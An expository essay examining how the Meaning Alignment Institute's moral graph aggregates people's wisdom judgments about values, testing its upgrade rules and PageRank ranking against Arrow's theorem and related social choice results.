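# Social choice properties of aggregating wisdom judgments into a moral graph

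## Moral graphs and the problem of combining judgments

A moral graph records which values people judge to be wiser than others, and in what situations. Each point is a short written statement of one value. Each arrow runs from a less wise value to a wiser one and is labelled with the kind of situation in which the comparison holds. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, published in August 2023 by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, proposed the idea. The graph is meant to let developers train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to act on the values ranked wisest.

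Developers' existing ways of specifying good behaviour for a model include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and constitutional AI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles and a model judges answers against it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that it is hard to tell which values lie behind RLHF comparisons, and that constitutional principles are too vague to settle particular cases. They want to train models on values that come from the public and that ordinary people can read and recognise as their own. Any such plan has to combine the answers of many people who disagree into one result. Scholars have studied that problem since the eighteenth century, and some of their best-known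 findings are discouraging.

### Values, contexts and upgrades

Klingefjord and colleagues use "value" in a narrow sense taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, to mean a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may check that it is open and that it allows for the intimacy the two of them want. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

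A values card describes one value with a title, a short summary, and a list of what a person who holds that value pays attention to when choosing. This detail distinguishes values that share a name. Three people who all prize honesty might have three different cards because one attends to the strength of the evidence behind a claim, another to the ways a listener could misread it, and the third to a bodily sense of whether the words are true.

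In one scenario in the institute's study, a parent asks ChatGPT how to make their ten-year-old son behave. He refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Participants produced cards including "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". The discipline card directs attention to role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from acting with discipline. The curiosity card directs attention to moments when someone's eyes light up with interest and to chances to guide that person towards a passion.

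The two cards were compared in the context "When motivation is an issue". A context is a short description of what is morally relevant in a situation. A language model wrote the contexts from the scenarios. Another context, "When advising someone in distress", could apply to a conversation on almost any topic.

To compare the cards, participants read a story written by GPT-4 about someone who moved from one value to the other. The narrator of the parenting story used to push through routines and follow role models, and often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that took no discipline, and the narrator concluded that curiosity can bring growth and achievement in a more enjoyable and lasting way. Participants then made a wisdom judgment by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether this person had become wiser. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning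 Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the study, stresses that nobody had to say which value they liked more.

For Klingefjord and colleagues, a person considers one value wiser than another in a context if, having learned to choose by the first, they no longer need to choose by the second there. They say this can happen either because the new value clarifies what was really important about the old one, an idea they draw from Taylor, or because it balances the old value against other important ones, as the philosopher Ruth Chang describes. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might find a further value that shows when each should come first. In the parenting story, the new value clarifies the old one. Both values aim at achievement and personal growth, and curiosity turns out to be the better route to them, so a parent who has learned to inspire curiosity can stop thinking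 about discipline.

The question does not quite match the definition, which concerns what a person needs in their own choices. The question is about a fictional character in a story written to make the change look like progress. The Meaning Alignment Institute treats the answer as a proxy for the view that the new value is more comprehensive than the old one. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the model could introduce bias into the stories it writes, and that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people.

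When enough participants agree that the move made the person wiser, the graph gains an upgrade, an arrow from the old value to the new one in that context. Participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor "fostering a healthy family environment" to be better than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those two a "shift in focus", because a parent who makes it has decided that some other good matters without learning anything new about the first. A moral graph can therefore leave two values unranked, whereas a ranked list must order them or call them tied.

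### The 2023 study

The institute ran its study in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI. It recruited 500 Americans online to match the country's population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three scenarios: the parent's question, a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, or a question about the weapons that the rioters of January 6 used at the US Capitol. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked them what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and about their own past choices or people they admired, until it could write a values card they accepted. The institute merged cards that expressed the same value. Each participant also judged three stories, giving at most about 1,500 wisdom judgments in total. The median participant needed 15 minutes. The whole process, called Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), produced a graph of 85 values and 100 upgrades. After seeing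 where their own value sat among its neighbours in the graph, 89% of participants thought its position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues published the method and results in March 2024.

### Aggregation rules and Condorcet's paradox

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, into collective results. Its central object is the aggregation rule, which assigns one collective result to each possible combination of individual inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* formally defines the rule as the complete table of inputs and results, so it does not matter whether people count the votes by hand or a computer runs a program. The rule does not have to be fair either. A dictatorship, in which the result always matches one fixed person's vote, is also an aggregation rule.

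Choosing a rule is fairly easy when there are only two options. Majority rule selects the option with more votes and declares a tie if the counts are equal. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that this is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes of mind. The last condition means that a voter's switch towards an option never hurts that option and is enough to break a tie in its favour.

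Pairwise majority voting extends majority rule to longer lists of options. It splits the decision into two-way contests, each won by the option that more voters prefer. Pairwise voting is a natural method for complicated questions because voters compare only two options at a time. An option that beats or ties with every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who advocated pairwise voting in a 1785 essay.

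Condorcet also found the problem with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters and three options. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. The three contests go as follows.

| Contest | How the voters divide | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 and 3 for A, 2 for B | A |
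| B against C | 1 and 2 for B, 3 for C | B |
| C against A | 2 and 3 for C, 1 for A | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent, and whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. Holding the contests in sequence and dropping each loser produces a winner, but the order determines which one, so a chair who knows the rankings and sets the order can choose the result. For example, if A faces B first, A advances and loses to C, but if B faces C first, B advances and loses to A.

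Adding voters does not remove the circle, which also appears when a third of a large electorate holds each of the three rankings. Rules other than pairwise majority have problems too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a few conditions that seem modest.

### The case against voting on values

Klingefjord and colleagues know this literature but object to voting for a different reason. They consider three ways of combining values. Voting would select the most popular ones. Averaging would turn each value into a list of numbers and find the midpoint. Bridging would favour values supported by people who otherwise differ most, which is roughly how Twitter chose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts. They think all three would lose two things that matter about values.

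The first is that values depend on context. Much apparent disagreement, they argue, comes from people living in different circumstances: one in a city and another in a small town, one alone and another in a family of twelve. Averaging their values discards the knowledge of which value is useful where. The second is that people learn, and their values improve as they meet new situations and notice things they had overlooked. A count of the values people hold today would capture "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

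They also have a more practical worry, that larger votes tend to offer fewer and cruder options, so more participation yields less detail. They think bridging rewards vagueness too, and point to Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. One resulting instruction was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Few people would oppose that instruction, but it is too vague to teach a model much.

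The dependence on context is an objection to a single vote meant to cover every situation, but not to a separate vote in each context, and a moral graph is also divided by context. The point about learning is a more serious objection to voting. The Meaning Alignment Institute found instances in which a Republican had voted for one value and a Democrat for another, and both then judged the same third value to be wiser than their own. A count of favourites would have recorded only the disagreement. But voters could have shown the same agreement on an ordinary ballot if they had read the cards for all three values and ranked them. The gain seems to come more from what people read and are asked than from avoiding a count.

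Klingefjord and colleagues also find markets and bargaining unsuitable, because those methods broker deals among small numbers of parties and a widely used AI model needs agreement on a much larger scale. They place the moral graph in a fourth family, which they call "under-theorized" and model on Wikipedia and the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. In these cases, a large group works on one shared data structure and ultimately approves of it. For that to work with values, the structure has to show how different people's contributions fit together. Two values may suit different contexts, one may correct an omission in another, or a third may balance two that conflict. The moral graph uses upgrades and their contexts to record these relationships.

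The comparison with Wikipedia fits the finished graph better than the process that produces it. Wikipedia's editors read one another's changes, argue, and rewrite the same article until most of them accept it. Each participant in MGE answers questions about a few pairs of values and cannot draw or erase arrows directly. Software counts the answers, which Klingefjord and colleagues call votes. A further calculation then picks the winning values from the finished graph. The 2023 study used PageRank, an algorithm first designed for ranking web pages. When the Meaning Alignment Institute first proposed the method, it said this step would need an "aggregation function" and described that as the one significant challenge in training a model on the graph. Together, the two steps turn many people's answers into one collective result, so they form an aggregation rule in the social choice sense.

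Klingefjord and colleagues, who invented the moral graph, write only that information about how values fit together "may" overcome some of the impasses of social choice theory, and they leave the argument for another occasion. They are encouraged by the economist Amartya Sen's view that the lesson of Arrow's theorem is to base collective decisions on richer information than preferences alone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) again contrasts the moral graph with voting, which treats values as competing preferences, but it lists as an open question which formal properties can be established for democratic ways of aggregating values. For the moral graph, the question is whether asking people which of two values is wiser in a given context avoids the known problems of asking them which of two options they prefer.

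## How judgments become upgrades and upgrades become winning values

The rule's social choice properties depend on the details of its two stages. A test first decides which pairs of values become upgrades, and PageRank scores then decide which value wins in each context. Klingefjord and colleagues describe both stages in their 2024 paper, but the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report differs on the first, and both documents omit some of the numbers that can decide the winner.

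### The formal definition

Klingefjord and colleagues define a moral graph as a collection of five sets:

G = (S, C, U, V, E)

S contains the scenarios, which are situations where it is unclear how a model should behave. In the 2023 study these were the three user questions. C contains the contexts and U the participants. V contains the values cards left after the software merges duplicates, and E contains the edges, each of which runs from one value to another and has a context. MGE is a function from (S, U), which the organisers supply, to (C, V, E).

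Software helps produce all three outputs. To build V, for example, it compared each new card with similar ones already in the pool, using a language model to determine whether any expressed the same value. One condition for a match was that people following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things. The participant then saw the existing card and rated how well it captured what they cared about. When the researchers checked these matches after the process, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

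The definition of E is less clear. In the formal text, an edge records that "a user thinks" one value is wiser than another, so ten people who agree about a pair would produce ten edges between the two values. Elsewhere in the paper, an edge stands for broad agreement, so the same ten people would produce one edge. The individual definition comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design, in which every edge was one user's vote. That design also stored users' votes for single values they thought a model should consider. The 100 edges in the published graph are upgrades rather than single judgments, because they represent agreement among participants.

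### From judgments to upgrades

A language model chooses which pairs people will judge. It groups values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other, then writes stories about moving between them. For each story, it first works out what both values are really about, then what the move clarified, and finally how each item on the old card changes. Participants see the three stories closest in theme to their own value, which the software finds by converting the texts to vectors and measuring the distances between them.

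This selection shapes the graph before anyone answers a question. The study's 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, even without dividing them by context, and participants gave at most about 1,500 judgments. Most of the missing arrows must therefore come from pairs that nobody judged. The people who judge a pair are also not a random sample of participants. Someone whose own card is about following religious teachings will mostly read stories about similar values, so people with religious values probably settle most of the upgrades among religious values.

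The two accounts then apply different tests to the answers. Klingefjord and colleagues create an edge if a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report lists four possible answers instead of yes, no and not sure: the move increased wisdom, decreased it, or switched to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the participant was unsure. The institute required most participants to see an increase. It also dropped the edge if a "substantial minority" thought it should point the other way, or if the answers had high entropy, meaning they were widely scattered among the four options.

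The answer options affect what the tests can detect. A "no" could mean that the person in the story became less wise, or only that they started caring about something else. Only the first meaning supports an arrow in the opposite direction. With three answers, the organisers could not tell how many people meant that the person became less wise unless they also asked about a story with the change reversed.

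Entropy comes from information theory. If pᵢ is the share of participants who gave answer i, the entropy of the answers is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 when the four answers are equally common. Suppose ten people judge a move from one value to another and answer as follows.

| Answer | Participants | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in wisdom | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
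| Decrease in wisdom | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Unrelated concern | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Not sure | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.57 |

Six out of ten is a majority, so the pair becomes an upgrade under the 2024 test. It could fail the 2023 test because two people in ten may count as a substantial minority, or because its entropy of 1.57 is close to the maximum. If the four people who did not see an increase had all been unsure, the majority would be the same size, but the entropy would fall to 0.97 and nobody would oppose the arrow.

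Entropy measures only how scattered the answers are. If six people see a decrease and four are unsure, the entropy is also 0.97. The institute therefore also needs the other two conditions, that most people see an increase and that few see a decrease.

The Meaning Alignment Institute does not say how large a minority counts as substantial or how much entropy counts as high. It refers readers to the project's code, and in January 2024 OpenAI publicly released the code from all the projects it had funded, alongside its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. The institute also announces three tests but lists only two. The missing test may be a minimum number of answers, because the report mentions 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider. The institute dropped two of those edges because of their direction.

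That count appears inconsistent with the 2024 paper, since 71 candidates cannot produce 100 upgrades. Perhaps Klingefjord and colleagues counted a pair once for every context in which it appeared, or accepted pairs with fewer answers. A minimum number of answers per pair would matter in a study of this size, because even if every judgment had gone to a pair that passed, 1,500 judgments would average only 15 for each of the 100 upgrades. With so few answers, the treatment of "not sure" can also decide the outcome. If five people answer yes, three answer no and two are unsure, yes has a majority only when the unsure answers are excluded. The paper does not specify whether it excludes them.

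The 2024 paper may describe the same procedure more briefly. Read literally, though, the two tests are different aggregation rules, because the same answers can produce an upgrade under one but not the other.

### From upgrades to winning values

Klingefjord and colleagues removed the upgrades in the one small cycle they found, then used PageRank to find the winning value for each context. PageRank was designed for web pages. It treats a link as a vote for the page it points to, and gives more weight to links from pages that score highly, and in a moral graph upgrades take the place of links.

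The paper contains no formula for this step. The standard one is easiest to follow when scaled so that a value with no upgrades leading to it scores 1:

score(v) = 1 + d × Σ score(u) / n(u)

The sum covers every value u that has an upgrade to v, and n(u) is the number of upgrades leaving u. A value with two outgoing upgrades therefore passes half of its support along each. The damping factor d, which is between 0 and 1 and usually 0.85, controls how much support carries over at each step. Programs normally rescale the scores to add up to 1, which does not change their order.

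The scores also describe a random walk. The walker moves from value to value, following an upgrade 85% of the time and otherwise jumping to a value picked at random. At a value with no outgoing upgrades, the walker always jumps. Over a long walk, the time spent at each value is proportional to its score.

For example, a context might have seven values. A1, A2 and A3 each have an upgrade to B, and B has an upgrade to C. Separately, G has an upgrade to F.

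A1, A2, A3 → B → C

G → F

No upgrades lead to A1, A2, A3 or G, so each scores 1. B receives support from three values and scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55. C receives support only from B, but B's score is high, so C scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02. F scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85.

| Value | Upgrades leading to it | Upgrades leaving it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 (each) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
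| B | 3 | 1 | 3.55 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4.02 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1.85 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C wins under PageRank. If the organisers counted the upgrades leading to each value, B would win with three, even though participants agreed that C is wiser than B. They could also look for undominated values, those with no upgrade to a wiser value, but this would return both C and F without choosing between them. No upgrade connects C and F, and C scores higher under PageRank only because more values lie below it.

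Whether PageRank ranks C above B also depends on the damping factor, d. B scores 1 + 3d and C scores 1 + d + 3d², so C wins only if d is greater than two thirds. At d = 0.5, B wins by 2.5 to 2.25. Neither the paper nor the 2023 report gives the damping factor used in the study, so the written rule does not determine the winner even in this simple case.

They also don't explain whether an upgrade with more agreement carries more weight. In the usual weighted PageRank, the weights determine how a value divides its support among its outgoing upgrades. Weights would change nothing in the example, where no value has more than one outgoing upgrade. But suppose A1 also had an upgrade to F, and nine people had agreed on the upgrade to B and three on the one to F. A1 would pass 0.425 to each without weights, but about 0.64 to B and 0.21 to F with weights based on these numbers.

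Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to use the scores in training. Human raters or a language model could judge how well each possible reply follows the highest-ranking value for the context, so only the winning value would matter. Alternatively, developers could generate a reply for every relevant value and train the model to prefer replies based on higher-ranked values, so the whole ranking would matter, including the order of values that nobody had compared. The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design left more room for several winners because its aggregation function returned a set of considerations, which could have included both C and F.

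### Why support passes along the arrows

Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because it lets judgments by different people build on one another. If one participant judges B wiser than A1 and another judges C wiser than B, the first judgment also counts in favour of C. They call this a transitive vote and point out that a simple count of votes for each value would lose it. They compare it to filling an unusual job. In a worldwide vote, most voters will never have heard of the best candidate, but asking everyone to name the best person they know, and then following the chain of referrals, might still reach that person.

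The Meaning Alignment Institute had made a similar argument in 2023 with three imaginary participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Since Alice considers Betty wise on this subject, the institute suggested, it might be reasonable to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too. The institute considered this especially fair when the graph has no cycles, because people then roughly agree on which direction leads to wiser values.

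The institute thought that following the arrows further up the graph might find wiser values but reduce legitimacy, because fewer people would have endorsed those values themselves. Counting only direct votes keeps the result closer to what people chose. The institute proposed a setting, h, for how far up the graph to go, and hoped to find a level at which a model would be wiser than most users expected but still recognisably based on their contributions. PageRank's damping factor, d, has a similar effect, since raising it lets support travel further, while at low values the ranking depends mostly on direct upgrades.

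The step from Alice to Carla is weaker than it looks, because approving of Betty's values card does not mean that Alice trusts Betty's judgment about other cards. In a chain of referrals, Betty would recommend Carla herself, but in MGE the upgrade from Betty's value to Carla's depends on whoever judged that story, and Betty may not have been among them. Because participants see stories close to their own values, Betty had a better chance than most of judging it, but the rule does not require her to agree.

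Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume transitivity. They believe it holds for at least one step, because most participants called their value's position fair after seeing a neighbouring value that others had judged wiser. That result suggests Alice would accept the ranking of Betty's value above her own, but it does not show that she would also accept the ranking of Carla's, which is two steps away. Using PageRank attributes that second judgment to her.

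They also offer evidence that PageRank favors the values of people with relevant experience. In the abortion scenario, a language model found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion. These participants expressed 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. As the researchers added judgments from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

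This is one value in one scenario, and the comparison changes both the question people answer and how their answers are counted. Informed Autonomy may have risen because people were asked which value is wiser instead of voting for one directly, and not because support passed along the arrows. Counting the upgrades that lead to each value would separate the two explanations, since it uses the same judgments as PageRank but passes no support along.

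## Arrow's theorem applied to the moral graph

Arrow's theorem covers rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking. It assumes a finite number of voters and at least three options. Each voter's ranking must be complete, which means that for any two options the voter puts one above the other or ties them. It must also be transitive: a voter who places A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also places A at least as high as C. The theorem concerns five conditions on the rule:

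- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks one option strictly above another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- Collective rationality: the collective ranking is itself complete and transitive.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose every strict preference automatically becomes the collective one.

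Arrow proved that no rule meets all five, so a rule that meets the first four must be a dictatorship.

### Why the theorem holds

In the proof, a group of voters is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. Weak Pareto makes the whole electorate decisive. The rest of the proof narrows this to smaller decisive groups until only one voter remains.

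The proof first shows that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose a group can place A above B in the collective ranking even when everyone outside it disagrees. Suppose also that everyone in the group ranks A above B and B above C, while everyone outside ranks B above both A and C. The collective ranking then places A above B because the group does, and B above C by weak Pareto, because everyone does. By transitivity, it places A above C. Outsiders may rank A and C either way, and by independence the collective ranking of A and C doesn't depend on where anyone places B. The group can therefore place A above C regardless of how outsiders rank them. Repeating the argument with other options covers every pair.

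Next, the proof splits a decisive group into two parts, X and Y. Members of X rank the options A, B, C, members of Y rank them B, C, A, and everyone else ranks them C, A, B. These are the three rankings from Condorcet's paradox. X and Y both place B above C, so the collective ranking does too. If it also places A above C, X has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers C to A. If it does not, C ranks at least as high as A by completeness. Since B is above C, B is then above A by transitivity, and only members of Y prefer B to A. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else and is therefore decisive on every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is the dictator.

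This argument holds whatever the rankings mean. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi restate the theorem for graphs, in which an arrow can stand for a preference, an attack by one argument on another, or a judgment of plausibility. Replacing "I prefer B" with "B is wiser" does not by itself avoid the theorem, though wisdom judgments might still contain information that a better rule could use.

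### Participants who judge only a few pairs

Applying the theorem to a moral graph means treating the values in one context as the options and the participants as the voters. A participant's judgment that value B is wiser than value A replaces a voter's ranking of B above A. The context needs at least three values, since majority rule satisfies Arrow's conditions when there are only two.

Arrow's theorem does not strictly apply to MGE as the Meaning Alignment Institute ran it, because the theorem assumes full rankings, which participants could not submit. A ranking of ten values determines the order of 45 pairs, whereas each participant judges only three stories, which may not even share a context. The theorem would apply if the organisers let everyone judge every pair, because full rankings would then be among the possible inputs.

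But collecting less information makes contradictions easier to produce. Suppose five people compare A with B and all find B wiser. Five others compare B with C and all find C wiser, and another five compare C with A and all find A wiser. The three upgrades form a cycle, even though everyone who judged the same pair agreed and nobody contradicted themselves. If the same 15 people had each ranked all three values, they could not have agreed unanimously on all three upgrades, because each person's ranking would have to be circular.

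Partial input also changes the meaning of weak Pareto. No pair in the 2023 study was shown to all 500 participants, so "everyone" in the condition has to mean everyone who judged the pair. The condition then does not apply to an upgrade that all 500 would have endorsed but the software never showed to anyone.

### The conditions at each stage

The test for upgrades satisfies independence because it uses only the answers about the pair being tested. It accepts any combination of answers. It also satisfies weak Pareto among those asked. If all of them say the move increased wisdom, there is a majority, no opposition and zero entropy, so the pair passes both published versions of the test as long as enough people answered. No participant is a dictator, because the count treats all answers alike, although the software's choice of stories gives some participants more influence over some parts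 of the graph.

The test does not satisfy collective rationality. It leaves pairs unranked when nobody judged them or when people disagree too much. It also does not guarantee transitivity, because participants can accept upgrades from A to B and from B to C without accepting one from A to C. Condorcet's three rankings would produce a cycle under the majority test.

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) studies a related model in which each person ranks values such as social fairness and economic viability. A person disregards an attack on an argument if the attacking argument appeals to a value they consider less important than the attacked argument's value, so each ranking produces a graph of the attacks that succeed. The paper proves that if the rule for combining these graphs has several natural properties, the collective graph sometimes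 matches no ranking of the values, even though each person's graph matches one.

Removing the upgrades in a cycle, as Klingefjord and colleagues did, violates independence, because answers about B and C or about C and A can remove the upgrade from A to B. It can also violate weak Pareto. In the example with 15 people, every upgrade in the cycle has unanimous support, so removing any of them overrides everyone who judged that pair.

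PageRank then restores collective rationality by giving each value a score, since ranking by score is always complete and transitive. It works on any graph and has no dictator, so Arrow's theorem implies that it violates independence or weak Pareto for some combinations of full rankings.

Ranking values by PageRank violates independence. In the earlier example with seven values, C beat F, but the two would tie without the three upgrades leading to B, even though no judgment about C or F had changed. Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because it counts transitive votes, which independence forbids.

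Weak Pareto holds if everyone ranks all the values and the organisers use the majority test without removing any upgrades. Suppose everyone ranks C above B. Anyone who ranks B above a value A then also ranks C above A, so every value with an upgrade to B also has an upgrade to C. C receives the same support from those values as B does, plus a share of B's score, so it finishes higher.

This guarantee no longer holds when participants judge only a few pairs. In the seven-value example, everyone asked could agree that C is wiser than B, yet B would outrank C at a damping factor of 0.5 because the three values with upgrades to B have none to C. Perhaps nobody compared those three values with C.

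| Condition | Upgrades | PageRank ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of judgments allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Weak Pareto | Yes, among those asked, unless organisers remove cycles | Guaranteed only with full rankings and no removed upgrades |
| Independence | Yes, unless organisers remove cycles | No |
| No dictator | Yes | Yes |
| Complete result | No | Yes |
| Transitive result | No | Yes |

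### Whether an incomplete result avoids the theorem

A defender of the moral graph could reply that it was never meant to rank every pair of values. Klingefjord and colleagues leave out conflicts they cannot resolve, which they say happens about 4% of the time, and call the resulting graph pluralistic because it leaves the model some discretion. Arrow's theorem requires a complete ranking, so it does not apply to a graph with gaps.

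However, a closely related theorem applies if the graph must be transitive. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark (1984) dropped only Arrow's completeness requirement and proved that every rule meeting the others has an oligarchy. When all members of this group of voters strictly prefer one option to another, the collective ranking follows them. When any single member prefers A to B, the collective ranking cannot place B above A or level with it. If two members have opposite preferences over a pair, the pair therefore stays unranked.

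The proof reuses the fact that a group decisive over one pair of values is decisive over all pairs. Suppose that in the smallest decisive group, one member ranks A above B and the others rank B above A. The collective ranking cannot then place B above A. Consider a value C that the dissenter ranks between A and B, the other members rank below both, and everyone outside the group ranks above B. The whole group ranks A above C, so the collective ranking does too. If it also placed B above A, transitivity would put B above C. But only the other members rank B above C, so they would be decisive without the dissenter, and the original group would not be the smallest decisive one.

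A dictator is an oligarchy of one person. At the other extreme, a rule that treats everyone alike must include everyone in the oligarchy, so each person can block any ranking. Weymark describes a trade-off between these extremes, in which the rule may leave more pairs unranked as more people share power.

Giving everyone a veto would remove most upgrades from a moral graph, including many that nearly everyone accepts. If 95% of the public would endorse an upgrade, a randomly chosen panel of 15 people would endorse it unanimously only about 46% of the time, and a panel of 500 almost never would.

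Treating disagreements as ties instead of gaps does not prevent an oligarchy. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that always give a complete result but need only be quasi-transitive, which means that strict rankings are transitive but ties need not be. For example, A can tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks above C. Together with unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto, these assumptions also produce an oligarchy. The only difference is that options tie when two members of the oligarchy disagree about them. Weymark points out that if no individual is indifferent between options, both types of oligarchy leave the same options undominated. A developer looking for the wisest values would then get the same set from either type.

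Gibbard and Weymark both assume that each person submits a complete ranking. Endriss and Grandi instead have each person submit a set of arrows between the same items, which brings their results closer to the moral graph. A rule then combines these sets into one graph. They assume that the rule includes every arrow that everyone submits and excludes every arrow that nobody submits, and that whether it includes an arrow depends only on who submitted that arrow.

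Their general theorem concerns a property that every individual graph has and that the collective graph must keep. They call the property "contagious" if, given suitable other arrows, including one arrow can require including a neighbouring one throughout the graph. It is "implicative" if two arrows can together require another, and "disjunctive" if there are cases in which at least one of two arrows must appear. With at least three items, a property that is contagious and implicative allows only oligarchies, and one that is also disjunctive allows only dictatorships.

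Transitivity is contagious and implicative, because arrows from A to B and from B to C require one from A to C. A rule that must preserve transitivity is therefore an oligarchy, even if people can leave some pairs unranked. If the rule must also preserve completeness, which is disjunctive, it is a dictatorship, and Arrow's theorem follows as a special case.

Another result from Endriss and Grandi concerns "connectedness", the requirement that whenever two values both improve on the same value, the graph must rank one of the two as wiser. This might appeal to anyone who wants a clear winner, but it leads to a dictatorship without any further requirement on the graph. Some branches of a moral graph may therefore go unranked not just out of modesty about hard cases, but because a rule that decides each arrow separately and has no dictator cannot guarantee a ranking for all of them.

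These results do not transfer perfectly to MGE. Endriss and Grandi treat an arrow that someone omits as one that the person does not accept, whereas MGE ignores people who never saw the pair. Endriss and Grandi's independence condition is also stricter than Arrow's. The 2023 test for upgrades counts people who saw a decrease in wisdom as well as those who saw an increase, which is more information than their condition allows, although all of it concerns a single pair.

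The moral graph avoids the oligarchy theorems mainly because its test for upgrades does not guarantee transitivity. This defence holds only while the graph is treated as a record of separate judgments. If developers conclude that C is wiser than A because there are upgrades from A to B and from B to C, their conclusion depends on judgments about B, which violates independence. PageRank follows chains of upgrades in this way, so an incomplete graph loses this defence once those chains determine which values win.

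### Vetoes when the graph only has to avoid cycles

A moral graph may not need to be transitive. If it has no cycles, following the upgrades always leads eventually to an undominated value, even if some arrows that transitivity would require are missing. Endriss and Grandi's theorem does not extend to this weaker requirement, because removing an arrow from a graph without cycles never creates a cycle, so the requirement never makes it necessary to include an arrow.

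*Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) describes a result that Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein published in 1972. If collective preferences never form a cycle and the rule satisfies the Pareto condition, independence and May's positive responsiveness, then some individual has a veto on every pair. Whenever this person prefers A to B, the group ranks A at least as high as B.

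For upgrades, a missing arrow can count as a tie, since this does not affect whether the graph has cycles. The majority test is then positively responsive when everyone ranks every value, because one change of mind can turn an even split into an upgrade. It also gives nobody a veto, so by the 1972 theorem it cannot guarantee a graph without cycles. Under the 2023 test, a pair with a majority in favour can still fail because of a substantial minority, and one change of mind may not be enough to make it pass. That test is therefore not positively responsive, and the 1972 theorem does not apply to it.

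In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) do not assume positive responsiveness, but they do assume that there are more options than individuals. They proved that some individual must then have a veto over at least a certain number of pairs of options. This minimum depends on the number of options and individuals, and it approaches the total number of pairs as the number of options grows. The 2023 study had 85 values and 500 participants, so it does not satisfy their assumption. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extends the results to such cases by considering vetoes held by groups instead of individuals.

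A short calculation shows how large those groups can be when a rule treats all people and all pairs alike. Suppose n people rank m values, and an upgrade needs the support of at least q of them. One person's ranking can agree with at most m − 1 of the m upgrades in a cycle through all the values, because agreeing with every one would make the ranking circular. All n people together therefore supply at most n(m − 1) judgments in favour of the cycle's upgrades, an average of n(m − 1)/m for each. No cycle can form if the threshold is higher than this average:

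q > n(m − 1)/m

Shorter cycles are harder to form, so the same threshold also prevents them. The next table applies the formula to an imaginary version of the study in which all 500 participants rank every value in a context.

| Values in the context | Supporters needed | Opponents who can block an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 334 | 167 |
| 5 | 401 | 100 |
| 10 | 451 | 50 |
| 85 | 495 | 6 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 |

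In Condorcet's example, each option won its contest with exactly two thirds of the votes, but the formula for three values requires more than two thirds. As the number of values grows, smaller groups must be able to block upgrades, until every individual has a veto.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's rule that a "substantial minority" can stop an upgrade is a group veto of this kind. Any large enough group of people who judged the pair and think the arrow should point the other way can use it. Unlike the individual veto in the 1972 theorem, it doesn't belong to particular people, and participants have no power over pairs they never saw. The rule is therefore much easier to defend than an oligarchy with a fixed membership. Still, when 15 people judge a pair, only a few may be needed for a veto, and the software's choice of stories may make those few unusually alike.

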